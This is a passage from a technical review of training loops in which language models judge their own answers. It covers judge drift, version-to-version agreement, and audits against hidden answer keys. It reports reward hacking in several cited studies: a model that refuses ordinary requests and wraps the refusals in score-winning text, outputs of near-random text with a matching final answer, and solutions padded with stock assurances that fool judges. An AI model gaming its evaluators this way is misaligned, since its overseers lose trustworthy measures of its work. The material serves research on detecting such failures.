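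Task performance improved while agreement slipped. After 400 steps, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 34.7% of the problems on a standard benchmark, compared with 32.1% for a model trained only on automated test results. This continuing improvement is weak evidence for Wu and colleagues' view that the verdicts stayed useful, because the automated tests supplied most of the reward and could have driven the late gains alone. A control experiment provides stronger evidence. After 270 steps, the model solved 33.2% with bonuses from its own verdicts, 30.9% with random bonuses of the same size, and 31.0% with no bonus. The verdicts must therefore have carried information at some point in the run. Switching to random bonuses only after agreement began to slip would test whether they still did by then.

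### Different judges, different sizes of effect

An outside judge can confirm that a model's answers changed but give a different estimate of how much. In the moral-argument experiment, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model score its own advice before and after training. The share it marked as indirect fell from 25.5% to 6.2%, a drop of 19.3 points. When a frozen 31-billion-parameter Gemma model scored the same advice, the drop was 10.6 points. The share marked as accepting the user's framing of a problem without question rose by 2.3 points when the smaller model scored it and by 4.3 points when the larger one did.

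Each version of the smaller model scored its own advice, so the 8.7-point gap on indirectness could arise because training made the smaller model less likely to rate advice as indirect, or because the larger model recognizes less indirectness in general. Scoring the later advice with the untrained small model would help separate these explanations.

The two judges also need to score the same items. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Keep or Roll Back?*, studied robots and driving systems that train on judged attempts, and checked their progress with an evaluator hidden from the training process. They split the gap between the reported gain and the hidden evaluator's gain into two parts:

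reported gain − hidden gain = (reported gain − true gain on the loop's own data) + (true gain on the loop's own data − hidden gain)

The first part is the judge's error, and the second is real improvement that does not carry over to new conditions. In one set of driving experiments, the systems improved on the loop's own data but got worse in Boston, a city not used in training. Even a judge that made no errors on the loop's own data would have approved 8 of 15 new versions. Similarly, if an outside judge tests a language model on new prompts while the model judges itself on its training prompts, some of their disagreement could come from the difference in prompts.

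### When the reference itself changes

A commercial reference judge stays frozen only as long as its provider keeps offering the same version. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions score the same machine-learning research proposals with the same prompt. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on a set of 48 proposals and by 0.73 on a larger set. If *DRACO* had switched to GPT-5.5 halfway through and the new judge had been similarly strict about app tasks, the false-pass rate would have jumped without any change in the model being tested.

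Newer versions can be stricter or more lenient, so no standard correction will work. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it wrote a specific justification for each. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals, by 0.80 standard deviations, but more lenient on strong ones, by 0.43. Subtracting an average difference would make Gemma's scores worse for some proposals. The old and new versions also ranked the proposals differently, with a Kendall's tau of 0.61 for Qwen and 0.51 for Gemma, compared with 0.68 to 0.82 when one of these versions scored the proposals twice.

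Upgrading the reference judge does not necessarily bring it closer to human judgment. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested six upgrades, three to larger Qwen3 models and three to newer MiniMax releases, on three sets of answer pairs. After correction for the number of tests, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a clear gain in accuracy, and only on two of the three sets. On the remaining set, the 32-billion-parameter judge was right 76.9% of the time and the 1.7-billion-parameter judge 77.9%.

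A developer who uses an open-weight reference can avoid the problem by storing the weights. Otherwise, the developer should have the old and new references score the same saved answers before the old one becomes unavailable. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 calls are enough to tell whether the new version has shifted its scores, changed how it ranks the answers or stopped distinguishing between them. A sample that small is less reliable for measuring the size of a shift, as the two GPT figures show. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), which concerns safety judges used in training, is stricter. It requires the developer to repeat the original validation on every stored item after any update, and to change the judge's confidence threshold only if the old one no longer meets the original requirement.

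### Shared blind spots

Two judges can agree because they make the same mistake, and adding more judges may not help much. Yang and colleagues sampled repeated verdicts from a single judge and measured how strongly the errors went together. On one test set, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. If K votes have an error correlation of ρ, their average is about as precise as that of

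K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Five votes with a correlation of 0.7 are worth about 1.3. Panels that mixed judges from different developers also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), the share of a model's answers to held-out problems that one judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, but the share that were correct did not detectably increase. A reference judge with the same weaknesses would have shown the same false progress.

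Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether an outside judge would catch this kind of failure. Their outside judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They used its scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges, froze those judges, and used them to train other models to answer general requests. Both the Qwen3 judge and gpt-oss-120b scored these models' answers from 0 to 9 as training went on.

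When the training judge gave its score without reasoning first, the outside judge, gpt-oss-120b, worked as intended. The training judge's scores climbed, in most cases to the maximum, while the outside judge's scores rose at first and then fell. Using a larger training judge delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

When the training judge had learned to reason by imitating gpt-oss-120b, both judges' scores rose together. But a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had learned to refuse ordinary requests and surround the refusal with text that earned high scores from judges. Even after the researchers rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn against this specific pattern, it still scored these responses highly. GPT-4.1, the judge on a public test, preferred the Llama model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

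Measuring the judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b before using them for training would not have predicted these outcomes. On ordinary answers, a 4-billion-parameter judge that had imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning scored 85.9 out of 100 for agreement with it, and a judge of the same size that had learned to reason without imitation scored 85.1. But models trained with the imitating judge got inflated scores from both that judge and gpt-oss-120b, while models trained with the other judge got inflated scores only from the judge they were trained with.

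The imitating judge may have inherited gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its reasoning. Or it may have been harder to fool with simple tricks, so that training continued until the model found a trick that worked on many judges. GPT-4.1's failure fits the second explanation better, because the training judge had never imitated GPT-4.1. However, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b come from the same developer, so they may share weaknesses. Liu and colleagues discovered the trick by reading the answers themselves, and found it in all of the more than 100 they inspected.

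## How far do successive versions of the same model disagree?

A developer can measure how much a model's verdicts have changed by comparing them with those of its saved earlier versions. This avoids the errors an outside judge would introduce, but it doesn't show whether the verdicts have improved.

### Ranking the same five answers twice

Wang and colleagues built such a comparison into training. In each round of their method, CREAM, the current model writes five answers to each prompt. The current model and the previous version both rank the five by implicit reward, measured against the initial model M0. Neither version writes out a verdict, so random sampling of verdicts cannot cause disagreement. The researchers compute Kendall's tau between the two rankings, average it over all prompts, and convert it to a consistency rate:

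C = (tau + 1) / 2

For example, suppose the two versions rank five answers like this:

| Answer | Rank by current model | Rank by previous model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 4 |

Five answers make ten pairs. The versions disagree on two of them (A against B, and D against E) and agree on eight, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Without ties, the consistency rate is the share of pairs that both versions put in the same order, which here is 0.8. Unrelated rankings would agree on half the pairs on average, giving a tau of 0 and a rate of 0.5.

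Two versions with an agreement rate of 0.8 can still choose different training data. In the example, the current model would train on A as the best answer and E as the worst, while the previous version would have chosen B and D. Wang and colleagues therefore also report how often both versions pick the same best and worst answers.

The initial model, M0, can't rank answers by implicit reward, because its reward relative to itself is zero for every answer. To get a ranking from M0, CREAM uses the model's log-probabilities instead.

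### What the rankings showed

The researchers compared CREAM with a plain self-rewarding loop that also ranked answers by implicit reward. These are the averages for Llama-3:

| | Plain, M2 and M1 | Plain, M3 and M2 | CREAM, M2 and M1 | CREAM, M3 and M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | −0.22 | −0.08 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Consistency rate | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Spearman's correlation, as reported | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
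| Same best and worst answers | 3% | 12% | 19% | 59% |

In the plain loop, M2 reversed M1's order on about 61% of pairs. The two versions chose the same training pair for 3% of prompts, less than the 5% expected from random rankings.

Wang and colleagues attribute low agreement to noise. They argue that when two answers are about equally good, small random changes in training can change which one the model ranks higher. That would explain a tau near 0, but not one of −0.22, which suggests that M2 tended to reverse M1's preferences. In theory, if a round of training exactly fit M1's own rewards, with M1 as the reference, tau would be 1, because the training would strengthen M1's preferences without reordering them. Real training fits a limited set of best-and-worst pairs, and only approximately, but it is not clear why that would reverse the preferences.

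There is also a problem with the reported figures. For five answers without ties, tau and Spearman's correlation (ρ) always satisfy

−1 ≤ 5 · tau − 4 · ρ ≤ 1

and so do their averages over many prompts. A mean tau of −0.22 therefore requires a mean Spearman correlation between −0.53 and −0.03. The reported 0.36 cannot describe the same rankings on the usual scale. The researchers may have rescaled Spearman's correlation to run from 0 to 1, as they did with tau. Undoing this would give −0.28, 0.00, 0.54 and 0.90, which all fit. The paper also gives two values for CREAM's first consistency rate, 0.73 in one table and 0.39 in another. The contrast between the two methods is safer to rely on than any of the exact levels, because all four measures show it.

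### Using disagreement to soften the labels

Ordinary DPO treats the label on every training pair as certain. CREAM trains on each pair in both directions, weighted by the consistency rate C:

loss = C · L(y₊ over y₋) + (1 − C) · L(y₋ over y₊)

L is the usual DPO loss. The combined loss is lowest when the model's implied probability of preferring y₊ equals C. When C is 0.92, training pushes the model to prefer y₊ by 92 to 8. When C is 0.5, training pushes it towards no preference, and at 0.39 it would push the model to prefer, by 61 to 39, the answer that the current model had ranked last.

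The table shows average accuracy on five public tests of science, commonsense and arithmetic questions, along with CREAM's agreement between each version and the one before.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 | M6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop, accuracy | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% | 79.3% | 75.6% | 68.6% |
| CREAM, accuracy | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% | 83.7% | 83.1% | 82.7% |
| CREAM, consistency rate | | 0.39 or 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

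The plain loop ended nearly 12 points below its starting accuracy, while CREAM peaked at M4 and lost only about a point. Softer labels clearly helped, but it is less clear that measuring the consistency rate did. CREAM applies one average rate to every pair in a round. When the researchers instead set the rate by hand, trying values from 0.1 to 0.9, accuracy at M3 was 81.3%, two points below CREAM's. Some of that gap may be variation between training runs, because 0.9 is very close to the measured rate of 0.92. Giving each prompt its own rate, which should work better if disagreement identifies doubtful labels, lowered accuracy at M3 to 82.2%.

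The previous version is also a less useful check when the model is weak. With Llama-2, accuracy after one round was 48.8% when CREAM compared the model's rankings with the previous version's and 50.2% when it compared them with a separate reward model's. With the stronger Llama-3, the choice made almost no difference (81.7% and 81.6%).

CREAM's high agreement comes partly from how it trains. Softer labels change the model less in each round, so neighbouring versions would agree more even if their verdicts were no better. In the extreme case, a model that stopped learning would have a perfect consistency rate of 1.

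### Agreement between two standards in one version

Zhou and colleagues found that a model's prompted verdicts and its implicit reward disagreed on about half of all pairs, and they tried to remove this disagreement through training. In their method, Self-Consistent Internal Rewards, each of these two standards gives a probability that one answer is better than the other. When either standard is at least 70% confident, training moves the other towards it. A further term rewards confident predictions, since otherwise both standards could agree by always giving 50%. The model then trains by DPO only on pairs where the two standards choose the same answer.

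Agreement rose over three rounds, and so did the quality of the answers. On AlpacaEval 2, a public test in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, the length-adjusted win rate of a Mistral-7B model rose from 10.8% to 24.9%. A plain self-rewarding loop stayed at about 10.7%. Removing the term that pulls the standards together from only the last round reduced the final win rate to 22.7%. This was still well above the previous round's 18.5%, so the other parts of the method produced much of that round's gain.

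The researchers also tested both standards on RewardBench. With the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, the two standards' shared verdicts became more accurate each round under the new method but gradually less accurate in the plain loop. Agreement between the standards was a sign of accuracy in both cases.

### Rewarding a judge for agreeing with itself

In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explicitly rewarded the judge for consistency. Their model, Qwen3-8B, writes four answers to a prompt and compares each of the six pairs four times, twice in each order. The 24 verdicts determine each answer's win rate, which serves as its reward and sets its place in an overall ranking. Each verdict then earns +1 if its winner ranks above its loser overall, −1 if it ranks below, and 0 if they tie. If the judge prefers answer W to answer X three times out of four, and W ranks higher overall,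 the one verdict for X earns −1.

Training raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 52.4% to 59.9%, but only to 54.5% without the reward for consistent verdicts. This is good evidence that more consistent verdicts made better training data, at least over the few dozen steps of these runs. But the main experiments measure answer quality, not whether the judge's verdicts match human ones.

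A judge can earn the reward by being consistent, even if it is inaccurate. If the judge always preferred the more ornate of two answers, all its verdicts would fit the overall ranking and earn +1. Ou and colleagues saw a simpler bias when they stopped swapping the order of the answers. The judge came to favour whichever answer came second, and the final win rate fell to 54.0%.

### Gains that reversed in the third round

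*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* describes DICE, a method that takes a model already trained with DPO and trains it further on pairs chosen by the model's own implicit reward. The researchers ran three rounds with each of two models. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, DICE | 18.2% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 20.6% |
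| Llama-3, prompted judge | 18.2% | 20.3% | 21.8% | 16.9% |
| Zephyr, DICE | 12.7% | 19.0% | 20.7% | 14.0% |
| Zephyr, prompted judge | 12.7% | 15.4% | 14.1% | 14.0% |

With DICE, both models improved through round 2, then lost most of their gains in a single round.

A worse judge is only one possible cause of the drop. The researchers reused the same prompts in every round, and they suspect that fresh prompts would have reduced the decline. Another of their experiments shows that a model can get worse without judging itself. When they trained Zephyr only on a fixed set of existing preference pairs, its win rate fell from 13.4% after one round to 5.0% after two. In the first round, they compared the implicit reward's judgments with GPT-4o's on 500 pairs, and the two agreed on 69.8%. Repeating that test on the same pairs in the third round would have shown whether the judge had become less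 accurate.

### Consistent but wrong

A judge's verdicts can be stable because they don't respond to changes in quality. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured whether judges keep their verdicts when only superficial features change, and whether they change them when the quality being judged changes. Judges that scored at least 0.90 on the first measure scored 0.945 on it overall, but only 0.319 on the second. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) similarly found that judges that reliably repeat their verdicts often have a severe bias towards answers in a particular position.

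In CREAM's results, M3 and M2 agreed on 92% of pairs, but the method's accuracy on pairs with known labels was at most 70%. If both figures held for the same pairs, each version would be wrong on at least 30% of them. Since the versions disagree on 8%, both would be wrong on at least 26% of the pairs.

Some interventions improve consistency without improving judgment. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues put four arbitrary worked examples in the prompt of their untrained Gemma model. With the examples, the order of the options affected its choice on 4.3% of moral dilemmas, down from 14.3% and lower than training achieved. Its tendency to side with whoever was telling the story did not improve. It was 48.8% with the examples and 45.3% without them.

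### When agreement becomes the target

A measure is less useful for monitoring once training rewards it. The clearest evidence comes from models rewarded for agreement among their own answers, which differs from agreement between versions. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model solve each mathematics problem 32 times. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one, and 0 otherwise.

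Rewarding the model for matching its own most common answer worked well at first, because that answer is often right. On a set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy on separate tests initially rose about as fast as in training with correct answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed just as the model's self-assigned reward jumped. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This raised the agreement rate, so anyone tracking only that rate would have thought training was still improving the model.

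*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from another model trained this way. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that 68.4 grams were needed but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a problem about a spinning wheel. All its attempts at each problem agreed, so they all earned the full reward. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports a less extreme case, in which agreement among a model's answers rose much faster under majority voting than under training with correct answers, but accuracy did not benefit.

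Encouraging the model to try a wider range of answers may not fix the problem. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that if a method encourages all answers equally, it preserves the order of their probabilities. The right answer can then keep appearing in the samples, but it cannot become more likely than a wrong answer that started out more likely.

CREAM puts less optimization pressure on its agreement measure than majority voting does, because it uses agreement to set the strength of the labels and never rewards the model for increasing agreement. But its consistency rate is still part of the training procedure, so an independent check would use something the procedure does not use, such as the model's prompted verdicts on a fixed set of answers.

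### Small steps can add up

A judge can agree closely with its predecessor in every round and still end up far from where it started. From M2 to M6, CREAM's consistency rates were 0.92, 0.87, 0.89 and 0.81, so successive versions disagreed on 8%, 13%, 11% and 19% of pairs. If these rates held on one fixed set of answers, M6 could disagree with M2 on anywhere from 0% of pairs, if later rounds undid earlier reversals, to 51%, if each round reversed different pairs. An unrelated judge would disagree with M2 about as often as that upper figure. If the reversals were random and independent, M6 would disagree with M2 on about 35% of pairs. Wang and colleagues do not report a direct comparison of the two.

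Each version therefore needs to be compared with the first judge as well as with its predecessor. The first judge is the earliest version that can apply the rubric when the judge is prompted, or M1 when implicit reward is measured against M0. If each version agrees closely with its predecessor but agreement with the first judge keeps falling, that would indicate gradual drift. Lower agreement with the predecessor than with the first judge would suggest that the standard is moving back and forth.

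These comparisons should use the same saved answers every time, as in a cross-scoring table. CREAM measures agreement on new answers in each round, so the agreement rate can change because the answers have become easier or harder to tell apart. For example, if a model's five answers to a prompt become nearly identical, a tiny change in the judge could reorder them.

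## What does a hidden answer key reveal?

Two versions of a judge can agree on a wrong verdict. For tasks with checkable answers, a hidden answer key can expose the mistake. The key holds ground truth, such as correct numbers or unit tests, that is withheld from both the judge and training. Because the key is tied to questions rather than to particular responses, as labels in an anchor set are, a program can use it to mark any answer the current model writes.

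### An audit on school mathematics

Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* uses GSM8K, a public set of grade-school word problems with numerical answers. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, answered training questions and judged its own answers without seeing the answer key. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer answers it had passed over those it had failed, and used the key to mark its answers to 1,319 separate test questions.

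With Qwen3-4B as its own judge, the pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, averaged over three runs. Accuracy stayed at about 20%.

That accuracy is low because Zhou turned off the model's thinking mode and required it to return a final answer and a short explanation in a fixed format. The same model solves about 93% of these problems when it can reason first. The audit therefore shows what can happen when most answers are wrong, which is unusual for this model on this test.

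In a control run, Zhou rewarded answers for matching the key. The pass rate did not inflate, so the judge's rewards, not DPO itself, caused the inflation in the main run. Accuracy did not improve in the control either, even though the verdicts were correct, so the main run's flat accuracy is weak evidence that bad verdicts prevented learning.

### How far the pass rate can exceed accuracy

Let a be the model's accuracy, t the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and f the false-pass rate. The judge's pass rate p is

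p = a·t + (1 − a)·f

Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap:

p − a = (1 − a)·f − a·(1 − t)

The first term counts wrong answers that pass, and the second counts correct answers that fail. The gap is largest, at 1 − a, when every answer passes and f and t are both 1. In Zhou's main run, the gap grew from 0.52 to 0.74, close to the limit of 0.80. A model with 93% accuracy could have a gap of at most 0.07.

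Zhou repeated the experiment with four sizes of Qwen3 on 128 of the test questions. Each model judged its own answers. The figures were measured after training and averaged over three runs.

| Model size | Pass rate | Accuracy | Gap | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 79% | 16% | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| 4 billion | 91% | 30% | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 8 billion | 95% | 33% | 0.62 | 0.67 |
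| 14 billion | 92% | 39% | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The larger models were more accurate, which lowered the limit, but they came closer to it than the smallest did.

A judge can make many mistakes even when the gap between its pass rate and the true accuracy is small, because wrongly passed answers can offset wrongly failed ones. Take a judge that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, an example from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). When 75% of the answers are correct, it passes 75% of them, although 15% of its verdicts are wrong. When 20% are correct, it passes 42%.

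If t and f are known from a small labelled sample, rearranging the formula recovers the accuracy:

a = (p − f) / (t − f)

This correction fails if the false-pass rate, f, has changed since the last measurement. Suppose accuracy is 30%, t is 0.95, and f has risen from 0.65 to 0.89. The pass rate is then about 91%, and correcting it with the old f of 0.65 gives an estimated accuracy of 86%. A self-rewarding run therefore needs new labels on new answers for each correction.

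### The answers changed

Zhou froze the first judge to test whether changes in the answers alone could raise the pass rate. The share of the model's wrong answers that this judge passed still rose from 65% to 89%, so the answers must have changed.

This is the answer part of a cross-scoring table, measured only on wrong answers. It is easier to interpret than the growing leniency in *DRACO*, where failures became rarer and perhaps harder to spot as the model improved. Here accuracy barely changed, so the share of wrong answers stayed about the same. The result shows that scores can inflate this much without any drift in the judge, though a judge that changes during training along with the answers may still drift.

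Judges that played no part in the training were fooled too. Zhou had models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families score the same answers. One outside judge passed 76% of wrong answers before training and 92% after. In one run, all three families passed the same 55% of the trained model's wrong answers, compared with the 47% expected if their mistakes had been independent. Of 255 answers that all three newly passed after training, 117 were to questions where none of them had passed the earlier answer. A fixed 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge passed 77% of the wrong answers.

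Requiring all three judges to approve an answer did not help when Zhou used their joint verdict as the reward. The panel's false-pass rate rose from 41% to 73%. The 14-billion-parameter judge, which had no role in that reward, went from passing 56% of wrong answers to 85%.

Selection can produce the same effect without changing any weights. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judge its own work. With one program per problem, the judge approved about 47% of the programs, and 27% passed hidden unit tests. When the judge picked its favourite of the 16 for each problem, it approved about 88% of its picks, but only 29% passed the tests.

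Training does not always lead to inflation. Zhou ran the mathematics experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge, and tested it on 256 questions each time. For the first three runs, a fixed Qwen3-4B judge also scored the answers.

| Run | Pass rate, Gemma judging itself | Accuracy by the key | Wrong answers passed by fixed Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% → 81% | 24% → 23% | 35% → 62% |
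| 2 | 66% → 86% | 24% → 23% | 35% → 64% |
| 3 | 65% → 60% | 24% → 23% | 35% → 31% |
| 4 | 65% → 82% | 24% → 25% | |
| 5 | 65% → 64% | 24% → 24% | |

The runs differed only in their random seeds. In the three inflated runs, many more answers also reached the length limit. The outside judge's false-pass rate rose only in the runs where Gemma's own pass rate rose, which again suggests that the change was in the answers. A developer who had tried only run 3 or run 5 would have concluded that the method was safe.

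### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's explanation is that a judge shown a proposed answer rates how plausible it looks. Even when told to solve the problem itself and to reject when uncertain, Qwen3-4B passed 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and counted a pass only if they matched. The false-pass rate fell to 1.2%, or about one wrong answer passed in the sample of 128 questions.

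This can work because, under the matching rule, a wrong answer passes only if the judge has made the same mistake. If the judge reaches its answer independently, its false-pass rate on typical questions can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. The observed 71.9% is about ten times that, so telling the judge to solve the problem had not made it independent of the answer it was shown.

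In a stricter version, the judge solves the problem without seeing the proposed answer. On the full test set, Qwen3-4B passed about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones, both before and after training. Zhou also used these verdicts as the training reward. Over three runs, the judge passed none of about 380 wrong answers. Accuracy stayed flat, as it had when the reward came from the answer key.

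Part of the improvement may come from extra computation. In the Gemma experiments, the ordinary judge could write up to 256 tokens, while the blind solver could reason first and write up to 2,048.

The method also needs a judge that can solve the problem. On the coding problems, Zhou had each judge pick the best of 16 programs and measured the gap between the pass rate of its picks and that of programs picked by unit tests. Answering first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter one, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

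This requirement is a particular problem for self-rewarding models. In Zhou's mathematics runs, only the judge could reason, so it was in effect a much better mathematician than the writer. If both reason equally well, the judge's own answer is another sample from the writer. A judge that passes only answers matching its own then rewards the model for agreeing with itself, as majority voting does.

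### Noisy verdicts that still helped

Self-judging has also produced real gains. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on calculus integrals, with a frozen copy of the untrained model as the judge. This judge passed about 10% of wrong answers and failed about 10% of correct ones when checked against known solutions. The false-pass rate rose slowly during training, but the model kept improving on training and test problems.

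Since the judge was frozen, the increase must have come from the answers. Simonds and colleagues trace it mainly to a fall in the number of wrong answers the judge correctly rejected. That number can fall simply because the model improves. If 5 of 50 wrong answers pass at first, and later 5 of 40 do, the false-pass rate rises from 10% to 12.5% even though the number of false passes stays the same. Some of the "false passes" were actually correct answers in a format the checking program could not read.

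The wording of the judge's instructions made a large difference on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Simonds and colleagues tried four prompts with the same frozen judge. The model learned to exploit the three less explicit prompts, and the judge began passing many wrong answers. With the most explicit prompt, the model improved by about 20%, the same as when a program checked the arithmetic instead. But the researchers had revised the prompts to reduce false passes. They could count those only because they had the program, so someone without an answer key would not have known which prompt to trust.

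A judge that changes during training can work well for a while too. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) also used GSM8K and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but let the model write out full solutions. The current model then read each solution, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% across six runs, almost exactly as it did with rewards from the answer key. A frozen copy of the initial judge gave similar results.

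When Rentschler and Roberts trained for much longer, the current judge's scores kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The solutions had become full of stock assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion. Averaging the current judge's scores with those of three frozen models from other developers smoothed training but did not prevent the collapse.

### A learner that lost its gains

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, followed self-judging over many more rounds. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, did 30 shopping tasks a day in WebShop, a simulated online store. Every night it trained on the attempts a judge accepted, and every morning it took a test of 50 other tasks, which the simulator scored from 0 to 100.

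The model's score started at 13. When training examples were chosen using the simulator's true reward, the average score reached 62 by day 7 and 63 by day 14. When the current model judged its own attempts, the score reached 55 by day 7 and then fell to 27. In a year-long version, the self-judge could also read the customer's comments. The score peaked at about 52 in the first week, fell to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5.

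Most of what the model learned, and later lost, was how to complete a purchase. In runs that collapsed, the model had largely stopped buying anything. Of the examples self-judging models accepted, 17% to 47% were failed attempts.

It is not clear whether the self-judge became more lenient. Kongsilp retested a separate, frozen judge on 302 saved customer reactions and its accuracy held steady (82.6%, then 82.8%), but he did not run an equivalent test on the self-judge. Unlike the true-reward runs, the self-judging runs also gave the model a second try after a rejected attempt and trained it on the resulting preference pairs, which could account for some of the difference in results.

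Models also collapsed when the judge did not change. In another experiment, a frozen judge decided which attempts to accept by reading the customer's reaction. It sometimes mistook polite thanks for approval, such as when a customer thanked the model for trying but left without buying. Across 20 runs with three versions of this judge, seven models trained on a failed attempt on the first night, and six of them scored 3 or less on day 14. Twelve of the other thirteen scored at least 28 that day. The remaining model, which never received a training example, scored lower.

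### What separates these cases

The share of accepted answers that are wrong explains much of the difference. At the start of Zhou's main run, the judge passed 72% of answers but only 20% of all answers were correct, so at least 72% of those it passed were wrong. In Simonds and colleagues' integration experiment, the model was right about 54% of the time. If the judge had accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of correct ones, about 9% of the answers it accepted would have been wrong. In Kongsilp's self-judging runs, the share was 17% to 47%, but a collapsed model produces mostly failures, so some of those failures are a result of the decline.

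These studies used different tasks and training methods, so the comparison is only suggestive. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tests this more directly. As in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, rewarding a model for matching its own most common answer first raised performance and then sharply lowered it. Performance stayed stable when the researchers removed the examples on which the most common answer was wrong, so rewarding wrong answers caused most of the decline.

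Low starting accuracy makes such errors more likely. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained in the same way on competition problems, where its most common answer was nearly always wrong. Its answers became almost unanimous, and its accuracy fell to zero.

A good start may only delay the problem. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared several methods that reward a model's confidence or its agreement with itself. Performance rose and then fell with every method, and when it fell depended mainly on whether the starting model was more confident when it was right. Training on small datasets avoided the collapse. The study did not include judges that apply a rubric, but Rentschler and Roberts' long runs followed the same pattern with a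 prompted judge. Simonds and colleagues' integration runs might have too if they had continued.

What the judge reads also affects how easily a model can mislead it. Simonds and colleagues showed their judge only the final answer. Zhou's judge also read a short explanation, and Rentschler and Roberts' judge read the whole solution, including the assurances that raised the scores it gave.

A model can get worse even when its judge accepts few failures. Kongsilp's most cautious frozen judge accepted about two attempts a day, and in four of its five runs at most 10% of the accepted attempts were failures. The models from those four runs scored 53 to 60 on day 14 but 9 to 22 on day 60. Kongsilp could not explain the decline. Running the true-reward version with only two examples a day would show whether too few examples caused it.

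### Self-scores compared with game rewards

In *S³Gym* (2026), a benchmark of seven text-based games, a model chooses each move and predicts its immediate reward. The game records the real reward as a hidden answer key that the model never sees. The researchers compared predicted and real rewards over 116,117 moves by seven commercial models. The models' weights did not change, so the table shows how well fixed models judge their own moves, not how their judging drifts.

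| Game | Model and game agreed on whether the move earned a reward | Model predicted a reward, game gave none | Model predicted none, game gave one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 50% | 37% | 14% |
| Trust Evolution | 67% | 29% | 4% |
| Minesweeper | 82% | 6% | 12% |
| Nullify | 83% | 17% | 0.4% |
| Tetris | 85% | 15% | 0.2% |
| Snake | 88% | 11% | 1% |
| Plants vs. Zombies | 88% | 3% | 9% |

The models usually erred by predicting rewards that weren't given, but in Minesweeper and Plants vs. Zombies they more often missed real ones. They did worst where the reward depended on an opponent's hidden strategy or the exact positions of many pieces. Most moves earned nothing, so a model that always predicted zero would often be right, which makes high agreement less impressive. High agreement can also hide errors in the size of a reward, as in Plants vs. Zombies, where the models were usually right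 about whether a move would earn something but badly wrong about how much.

More accurate self-scoring did not predict faster improvement. The researchers gave the models a record of their earlier games, then checked whether more accurate scoring in one block of games was followed by a larger gain on the next test. The correlation was −0.01, but each test had only three games, so random variation could have hidden a modest relationship.

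The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B for 19 rounds on games it had played and scored itself. Its score in Trust Evolution rose from 0 to a peak of 30. Its score in Plants vs. Zombies fell from 23 to 6 after the first round and stayed there. Its scores in three other games never rose above zero. Bad self-scores could have caused the fall, but so could the change from lenient practice rules to stricter test rules. Training on the games' real rewards would help separate these explanations.

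### Tasks without an answer key

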